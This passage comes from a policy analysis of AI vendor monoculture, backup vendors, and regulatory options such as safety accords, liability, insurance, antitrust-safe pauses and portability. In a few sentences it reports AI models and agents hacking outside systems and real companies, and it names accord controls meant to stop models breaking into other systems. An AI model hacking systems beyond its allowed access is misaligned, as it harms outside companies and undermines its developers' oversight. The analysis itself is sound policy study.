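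If both firms use the tool, they see the same ranking, so when one misses the engineer, the other does too, and one of them hires the engineer 70 per cent of the time. If both rely on their staff, they both miss the engineer only 25 per cent of the time, so one of them hires the engineer 75 per cent of the time. Yet neither firm will give up the tool. When both use it, each has a 35 per cent chance of hiring the engineer, and a firm that went back to its own staff would have a 32.5 per cent chance. A firm whose rival relies on its staff would gain even more by adopting the tool. Both firms therefore keep the tool, though each would have a better chance if both gave it up, much like the two developers that each cut their testing.

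If two vendors' tools were used instead of one, the result would depend on how often both missed the same people. Bommasani and colleagues (2022) used the term "outcome homogenisation" for the same people getting the same decision from systems that different organisations deploy separately. They suggested that models with shared components, such as training data, would be more likely to produce it.

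Kim and colleagues tested this with a simulated job market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. If every firm used the same model for the same job, 75 per cent of applicants would get no interviews. When 20 firms each used a model picked at random, about 20 per cent got none. If each firm had instead chosen applicants at random, independently of the others, the figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or 0.3 per cent. Using several models therefore shut out far fewer applicants than using one, but still far more than independent choices would have. It isn't clear how much of the 20 per cent is a problem, since any competent recruiter would presumably have turned some of those applicants down as unsuited to the job.

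Others think the danger is overstated. Peng and Garg (2024), as described by Kim and colleagues, show that monoculture can help applicants on average. In their model, about the same number of people get jobs with or without monoculture, but under monoculture the applicants whom firms like get several offers to choose from. However, *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) notes that results also vary more for applicants at high risk. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) conclude that monoculture is less of a problem than its critics suppose, and they doubt that it makes people more likely to be shut out everywhere. Raghavan's view carries some weight because he is one of the two people who started the debate.

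Most of this theory is about who gets a job or a loan, but the case for diversity is stronger when the harm comes from many failures happening at once. If a fault in a hospital's model causes it to miss a tumour, a patient is harmed. If half the country's hospitals use that model, the health system may also have to call back thousands of patients at the same time.

Variety among models may also be hard to get when it is needed. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* cites an experiment by Ballestero and colleagues in which language models played games that sometimes rewarded players for choosing differently from each other. People adapted to this, but the models kept making similar choices. But *Monoculture Robust Learning* cites work by Black and colleagues showing that a task often has many equally accurate models that disagree about individual cases. If that holds for a hospital's task, the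 hospital could look for a second model that is as accurate as its first but wrong about different patients.

### When a vendor is banned or goes bankrupt

A vendor can also become unavailable for reasons unrelated to its technology. In 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The dispute began when Anthropic asked for assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused to accept any restrictions. On September 25 a federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. In August a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech.

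Claude kept working throughout, so a record of outages would not show this kind of loss. It can affect only one group of customers, and it has no obvious end date. A backup model that can fill in for an afternoon might not be good enough to use for a year, so a deployer at risk of such an exclusion needs a second vendor that could do the whole job, even if switching takes some months.

The risk also extends to other vendors. The court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Other vendors that run and update their own models have the same ability, so the government could make the same argument against them in a future dispute.

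Competition between vendors makes it easier for a customer to exclude one of them. The Pentagon could turn to other frontier developers, which makes the military more resilient. But a vendor that insists on limits to the use of its models may lose the business to one that doesn't, and in this case that weakens a restriction the vendor regarded as a matter of safety.

Financial failure is different because a vendor's service may continue under a new owner. Character.AI, a companion service once valued at more than $1 billion, announced its bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, after lawsuits over the deaths of underage users. In early December, a buyer won its platform at auction for just over $32 million, subject to court approval. Character.AI says the service will keep running, so most users had weeks of warning and may never lose the product. Users under 18 are an exception because the company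 says their accounts and data will not go to the buyer.

The records a vendor holds are harder to replace than its model. Character.AI's adult users could find another chatbot, but it would not have their past conversations. Those conversations were among the assets for sale, and 42 state attorneys general objected to their transfer. A hospital whose vendor went bankrupt would also want to know who would own its patients' notes. It would be better protected if it kept its own copies and its contract required the vendor to delete all others.

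### What a second vendor costs

Adding vendors protects against outages but increases the risk of a data leak. A deployer that can switch at once loses service only if all its vendors fail, but one careless vendor is enough to leak patient records. Suppose each vendor has a 1 per cent chance a year of leaking the data it holds. A hospital that gives its records to four vendors then has a 3.9 per cent chance a year of a leak, the same figure as for the days when some vendor is down. Even an unused backup vendor adds to this risk if it has access to the records.

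Switching in a hurry can remove safeguards. Websites that bypassed Cloudflare in November 2025 got their visitors back but lost the filter that had been stopping attacks. Aaron Turner, a security specialist at IANS Research, told Krebs on Security that several well-known sites did this for about eight hours. He warned that criminals might have noticed and said the sites should check whether anyone had broken in and stayed. An AI deployer could lose protection in the same way, for instance if its usual vendor blocks requests to reveal patients' details and the backup does not.

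Switching vendors can disrupt a service by changing the model's behaviour without fixing the old fault. *Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses* (2026) compared how models from OpenAI and Anthropic recommend brands to shoppers. The two vendors' models tended to leave out the same little-known brands but differed in which of the others they promoted. The Anthropic models relied more on their training, and the OpenAI models more on search results. A shopping service that switched between them would have had to explain the changed recommendations to its customers, and the little-known brands would still have been missing.

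Adding vendors may also mean using weaker ones. Suppose a hospital's main model makes a dangerous error in 1 per cent of cases and the next-best model makes one in 2 per cent. The number of errors in 100,000 cases depends on how the hospital uses the second model:

| Use of the weaker model | Dangerous errors in 100,000 cases |
|---|---|
| Never | 1,000 |
| Only when the main model is down (1% of cases) | 1,010 |
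| Always for 5% of cases | 1,050 |
| Always for half of the cases | 1,500 |

Keeping the weaker vendor in reserve leads to ten extra errors, which is probably much less harm than having no assistant on the days the backup is used. Splitting the work evenly leads to 500. But an idle backup may be out of date or wrongly connected when the hospital needs it. Sending it a small share of ordinary cases would reveal such problems early. This would add about 50 errors, or fewer if the hospital chose cases that doctors were going to check anyway.

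## Which rules could keep many vendors without rewarding weaker safety?

A hospital can arrange its own backup vendor, but it cannot stop vendors from cutting their tests to keep up with one another. Rules that apply to every vendor might prevent this, but complying with a strict rule can cost enough to drive some vendors out of business, which leaves hospitals with fewer backups.

### What exists in late 2026

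The most prominent American measure is voluntary. On September 29, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the term Trump wants the government to use for AI.) Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that companies should set up for their frontier models:

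1. Internal controls monitor each model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. A committee of independent directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

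The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. Gan expects the accord to leave the race unchanged because it has no penalties and no limit on speed. Trump called it morally binding. Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start", according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

The fourth layer could still matter. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An internal team can do little when executives ignore it, but independent directors can overrule those executives if someone tells the directors about the warnings.

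Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk (The Next Web, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, 2026). Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call but did sign a separate accord, which Microsoft did not. The American and Chinese governments did not sign the Paris Call.

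Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three stronger proposals from members of Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None had become law by December 4.

| Measure | Status | What it adds | Does it bind all rivals equally? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Signed, voluntary | Four layers of controls and audits | No, only six companies signed |
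| Paris Call | Signed, voluntary | Some outside testing, incident alerts | No, only ten companies signed |
| FRONTIER Act | Proposed | Evaluations and power to block models, but no binding federal safety standards | Probably, within the United States |
| MONITOR Act | Proposed | Government approval before an advanced model's release | Probably, within the United States |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies, liability to third parties, possible limits on the growth of capabilities | Probably, within the United States |

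Most measures in the SAFE AI Act would not take effect for 18 months, long enough for a developer to replace its best model several times. None of the three would override stronger state laws. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), state lawmakers called recent reports of AI agents hacking real companies a warning shot.

### Minimum standards

A minimum safety standard prevents developers from getting ahead by doing less than it requires. If a law required six months of testing, the two developers in the first section could both test for six months without either falling behind the other.

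The law also has to make cheating unprofitable. The vendor in the earlier reputation example saves $15 million by skipping its tests and expects to lose $10 million in future business, so it expects to come out $5 million ahead. If inspectors would catch it 40 per cent of the time, the fine has to exceed $12.5 million to remove that gain. At 10 per cent, the fine has to exceed $50 million, which a start-up could not pay.

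The MONITOR Act's approach avoids this problem because vendors can't sell a model without approval. But a slow regulator would delay safer models as well as dangerous ones, and customers would keep using the old models in the meantime.

Bank capital rules are the closest established example. Every bank under the same supervisor must meet them, so a careful bank doesn't lose business to a local rival that holds less capital. The banking research described earlier suggests such rules can change how competition affects risk, though some safeguards seemed to make competition more harmful.

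Supervisors can measure a bank's capital in money, but AI safety has no common unit. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) makes a similar criticism of OpenAI's proposed federal framework, whose severe-risk evaluations, comparable safety reports and outside audits all depend on earlier steps that OpenAI did not spell out. For example, an auditor cannot fail a model until someone has set the tests and the pass mark. Even then, a developer that chooses its own auditor can look for a lenient one.

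There is little evidence on how much a binding standard would achieve. Gan cites an estimate from the AI Futures Project for a worked example that includes such a rule: outside assessors estimate each company's risk, and the government caps it. Nobody has built this system, but the project's forecasters made an informed guess that it would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 per cent to about 40 per cent.

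A standard can also weaken a vendor's other reasons to be careful. Suppose required tests cost a vendor $3 million a year and cut its annual profit from $5 million to $2 million. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, its franchise value (the present value of its future profits) falls from $50 million to $20 million. The vendor will pass the required tests, but it has less to lose if a danger they do not cover causes harm. Hellmann and colleagues found the same problem with expensive capital requirements for banks. The effect is smaller if all vendors face the same cost and can pass it on to customers.

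### Liability and compulsory insurance

Liability gives a vendor a financial reason to prevent harm to outsiders, but it does not deter a vendor that could never pay the damages. Compulsory insurance can solve that problem because the vendor pays premiums before anyone is harmed.

In the earlier liability example, skipping the tests raised the vendor's expected liability by $7.5 million. An insurer that could see whether the vendor tested would charge at least that much more if the vendor did not. The higher premium and the $10 million of lost business would then add up to at least $17.5 million, while skipping the tests would save only $15 million, so even a start-up with $2 million in the bank would find it cheaper to test.

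This calculation fails if the insurer cannot tell careful vendors from careless ones. It then charges everyone the same, and the vendor skips the tests knowing that the insurer will pay the victims. Competition between insurers can also make skipping the tests worthwhile again. If they discount their policies to win business and charge a careless vendor only $4 million extra, the cost of skipping falls to $14 million.

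Trout finds that insurers in other industries have a mixed record on safety. Some have enforced safety codes, audited their customers and paid for safety research. Others have charged too little to win market share, or encouraged customers to comply superficially and hide information. Trout concludes that insurance has the most potential to reduce harm from catastrophes that affect third parties, where market pressure is weakest.

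Trout therefore recommends a narrow mandate. It would require a few major developers to insure against the catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude, preferably through a single specialised mutual, an insurer that its customers own. The rule would bar pure captives, insurers that a company owns to cover itself, because a captive may have little reason to be strict with its owner.

In a mutual insurer, each developer would help pay for its rivals' disasters, so it would have a reason to insist that they take care. But the insurer would need to know a lot about each developer's plans, which could raise antitrust problems. If it misjudged a danger, the mistake would affect every developer at once. And no insurer could pay for the worst outcomes, so the threat of a higher premium wouldn't reflect the full harm they would do.

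The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, an area where customers have little influence. A company that an AI agent hacks may not be a customer of the agent's developer, and if it isn't, it cannot punish the developer by switching to another vendor.

### Agreements between rivals

Developers could also agree to slow down. Anthropic wrote in June that it expected to slow or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

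American antitrust law makes it risky for AI vendors to agree to a pause. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. But they treat a few kinds, including agreements between competitors to limit output, as illegal whatever the reason for them. Felstead (2026) argues in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a court could put a coordinated pause in this group.

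Alaga and Schuett have proposed the most developed scheme for such a pause. When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer stops work on it and notifies the others, who stop work on similar models. They investigate the danger and start again once they meet agreed safety thresholds. Felstead compares the legal risk of different versions:

| Form of pause | Antitrust risk | Weakness |
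|---|---|---|
| Each developer decides alone | Low | Rivals can carry on |
| Each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who can trigger a pause | Medium | One developer's failed test still stops its rivals' work |
| Developers sign a formal agreement | High | A court may condemn it without considering its benefits |
| A statute requires every developer to pause | Very low | Congress has to pass it |

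A pause works best when developers commit to it, verify one another's compliance and punish defectors, but Felstead points out that these features also help prove an illegal agreement. A safety defence might fail. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), engineers argued that competitive bidding would endanger the public, and the Supreme Court called their argument a "frontal assault" on the Sherman Act.

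On September 18, six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini filed an antitrust lawsuit against the companies behind them. Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the subscribers accuse the companies of illegally agreeing to slow development and so reducing the value of paid subscriptions. The subscribers do not object to the companies asking for regulation or for an antitrust exemption.

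Their complaint relies on public statements, as Stan (2026) notes in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. Amodei asked for a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations, while Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption to begin building public confidence in its safety. Statements of support are weaker evidence of an agreement than a signed contract, and Anthropic and OpenAI both released new models ten days after the essay. But even a weak case can discourage cooperation, because a defendant can spend years in court and pay triple damages if it loses.

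Few antitrust specialists seem to want a broad exemption. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) surveyed a panel of experts. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the antitrust agencies would help. One pointed out that industries have often used safety as an excuse for standards that restrict competition. The panel's arguments are useful, but because the Chamber chose its members, their views may not represent those of specialists in general.

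The US antitrust agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in 2024 and have since opened an inquiry into replacing them. Companies can also ask the Justice Department to review a particular plan in advance. New guidelines or an advance review could help developers share safety work, which carries less legal risk than slowing development together.

Competing developers already cooperate on some safety work. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) mentions a joint exercise in which OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, and an information-sharing arrangement through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Developers could also report near misses to one another or pool computing power for safety tests, but they would have to avoid sharing prices or product plans.

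The U.S. Senate bill *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (July 2026) contains an antitrust exemption for work on AI security. The threats it defines include theft of a model's parameters, hidden backdoors and distillation, which here means copying a model's abilities by collecting large numbers of its answers. An earlier Lawfare article suggests that Congress could base an exemption for safety work on the existing one for sharing information about cyberattacks.

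Developers may be able to slow down without an antitrust exemption. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms that can see each other's progress can sometimes keep to a safe pace without an agreement, and American antitrust law punishes agreements rather than similar decisions that companies reach separately. Governments could make this easier by requiring every developer to disclose its internal progress to outside evaluators.

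Such informal restraint would be fragile. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that developers need predictable, verifiable pacing, not just occasional decisions to slow down. He also wants them to use the extra time to build controls that prevent harm. A developer that delays a model for three months without improving its safeguards gains little.

### Portability and interoperability

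Portability rules let customers take their data with them when they leave a vendor. Interoperability rules make products work together, for example by requiring vendors to accept requests in a common format. Both make it easier to switch vendors, which can reduce downtime and help customers punish a careless vendor by leaving.

The European Union's Data Act, which began to apply in September 2025, gives cloud customers a right to switch providers. As adopted in 2023, it caps the notice they must give at two months and bans switching charges from January 2027. A similar rule for AI could cover the instructions a deployer has written, the examples it used to adapt a model, and its records of past conversations.

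A portability rule would shorten only part of a switch. Suppose a hospital needs one month to move its data and connections to a new assistant and three months to test the assistant on its own cases. If portability cuts the move to a week, the switch still takes more than three months. To replace a failed vendor quickly, the hospital has to test a replacement in advance. Regulators could require this for critical services, as they already require banks to plan for failures.

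Easy switching also does little for safety when customers cannot see the danger. In the earlier reputation example, a vendor with a yearly profit of $5 million tested its product only if skipping the tests carried more than a 30 per cent chance of losing its customers. That chance is the probability that customers discover the fault multiplied by the probability that they then leave:

| Chance of discovery | Chance of leaving after discovery | Chance of losing customers | Does the vendor test? |
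|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 20% | No |
| 50% | 80% | 40% | Yes |
| 10% | 80% | 8% | No |
| 10% | 100% | 10% | No |

Free and instant switching is not enough to stop competition from rewarding weaker safety if customers discover only one fault in ten. A portability rule therefore needs to be paired with a rule that makes faults visible, such as a public register of serious incidents.

The research on software patches supports this combination, but the research on emissions tests suggests that customers may use easy switching to find a lenient vendor. Portability could also intensify a race between vendors if customers always moved to the newest model.

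### Fewer developers, or a public one

A government could limit the number of frontier developers by issuing only a few licences. This is meant to reduce the pressure that each new rival adds, and the main support for it is theoretical. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues favour consolidation, but in Polborn's model two developers is the most dangerous number under some conditions. A government that reduced four developers to two might therefore make the race riskier and leave fewer backups.

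The American towns that made it harder to open a bank had fewer bank failures but also less credit. Licences would also give the government a lot of power over the companies that hold them. The Pentagon has already excluded Anthropic in a dispute over how the military could use Claude. An official who could cancel a developer's licence might use that threat to make the developer remove a safeguard as easily as to make it add one.

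The Future of Life Institute (2025), a group concerned with extreme risks from technology, asked the US government to require an off-switch in advanced AI systems and to enforce antitrust law against consolidation. These requests are compatible as long as the safety rules do not drive developers out of the market.

A public developer would add a supplier that did not need to win customers. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that such a developer could make a race safer if it put safety first. It could also keep essential services running when a private vendor failed. But a government that feared falling behind another country might push its own developer to go faster, and the government would then be both regulator and competitor.

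### When a safety rule removes vendors

The conflict between safety and the number of vendors comes mainly from fixed costs. A vendor has to run the same tests whether it serves ten hospitals or a hundred, so the cost per customer is highest for small vendors.

Suppose vendors of diagnostic assistants serve 120 hospitals and split earnings of $120 million a year equally, before fixed costs. Each vendor has fixed costs of $10 million a year, so the market can support twelve. The table shows what might happen as the required tests become more expensive. All the numbers are invented.

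| Cost of required tests per vendor | Vendors that survive | Hospitals that lose their assistant when one vendor fails | Dangerous errors a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 10 | 240 |
| $5 million | 8 | 15 | 120 |
| $20 million | 4 | 30 | 80 |
| $50 million | 2 | 60 | 70 |

The first $5 million is easy to justify because it halves errors and still leaves hospitals eight vendors to choose from. The last step prevents only ten more errors a year and doubles the size of an outage, so it is hard to justify. If one of the two remaining vendors failed, the other would also have to double its capacity to take over the failed vendor's customers.

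Losing vendors matters less when there are many to begin with. A hospital needs only one good backup, so going from twelve vendors to four barely reduces resilience if those four use different clouds.

An exemption for small vendors would keep more of them in business, but it would also reward weaker safety, because customers might move to an exempt vendor for its lower price. Sharing the cost of testing is usually better. If eight vendors each develop a $40 million set of tests, they spend $320 million in total, but if they develop one set together, each pays $5 million. However, all eight will then miss any danger that the shared tests miss. A regulator could reduce this risk by adding a few tests of its own and changing them often.

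### Do common rules protect incumbents?

Established companies can afford to comply with rules that newcomers cannot, so they may support regulation to keep rivals out. Fudenberg and Koh cite Doctorow (2026) and Horowitz (2026) as critics who warn that government intervention in AI could mainly protect established companies and their profits.

Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), raised the same concern three days after Amodei's essay. He said that companies asking for regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time want barriers to protect them from challengers (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). The administration later called the companies' request "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao (2026) call it a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

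The objection is strong against the exemption, which would let the leading companies decide together how fast to compete. It is weaker against a binding standard, because a law that requires every developer to test its models does not allow rivals to make private deals. One member of the Chamber's panel opposed any exemption and wanted regulation instead, arguing that the major developers had shown they would not protect the public on their own.

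How much a standard protects incumbents also depends on whether it applies to companies that train models or companies that build on them. Anthropic reportedly pays SpaceX about $40 million a day to rent a data centre in Memphis. A rule that cost each frontier developer $50 million a year would equal little more than a day of that rent, so it would hardly affect who could enter. The same $50 million would bankrupt most companies that sell note-taking tools to hospitals. Expensive rules should therefore apply to the companies that train the most capable models, and cheaper rules to the companies that build on those models.

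Large companies do not all want the same rules, either. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta backed a letter in favour of open-weight models shortly before employees of many AI companies called for a way to control the pace of AI. Meta's chief scientist signed the second letter the same day its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, attacked rival developers for their talk of doom. These disagreements make a single plan to shut out newcomers less likely, though all of them may still be acting in their own interest.

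### Will foreign and open-weight rivals take the lead?

A national law does not bind developers in other countries, so if American developers slow down to comply with one, Chinese developers may overtake them. Many of the strongest open-weight models are already Chinese. According to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, distilling American models helps Chinese developers stay only months behind.

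The size of this problem depends on the rule. Suppose American developers lead by four months and a new law adds three months of testing before each release. Their lead in released models falls to one month but stops shrinking there, because they can train the next model while testing the last one. If half of the followers' progress comes from copying released American models, the delay also sets the followers back by about six weeks, and the lead falls only to two and a half months.

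A limit on the speed of development would set developers back more than a fixed period of testing, because the delay grows every year. If American developers work at 80 per cent of their former speed and their rivals do not slow down, the Americans lose 2.4 months of progress every year. A four-month lead would be gone in 20 months. The objection that foreign rivals will catch up is therefore much stronger against a long slowdown in one country than against a fixed period of testing.

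Better security could let developers slow down. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when every team knows the others' capabilities, a leader with a larger lead can take more precautions. Preventing theft and distillation of their models would help American developers keep their lead. Developers can cooperate on security without agreeing to limit their output, which is a good reason to treat it separately from cooperation on speed.

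Governments can also apply a standard to everyone who sells in their market, wherever the developer is. A hospital regulator could require every AI assistant to pass certain tests, including assistants built on a Chinese or open-weight model. This would protect patients without putting domestic vendors at a disadvantage at home. It would not stop a criminal from downloading a dangerous model. A rule for the most serious dangers therefore has to take effect before the developer publishes the model, and foreign developers would have to obey it too.

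That requires some agreement between governments. Fudenberg and Koh think their results may also apply to competition between the United States and China. This suggests both countries could hold back if they feared the same disaster and could see each other's progress. Fudenberg and Koh also mention proposals in which each country enforces restraint by threatening to sabotage the other's data centres. An attack based on a mistaken suspicion could start a wider conflict, so shared inspections would be a much safer way to build trust. Neither the White House Accord nor the Paris Call includes shared inspections with China.
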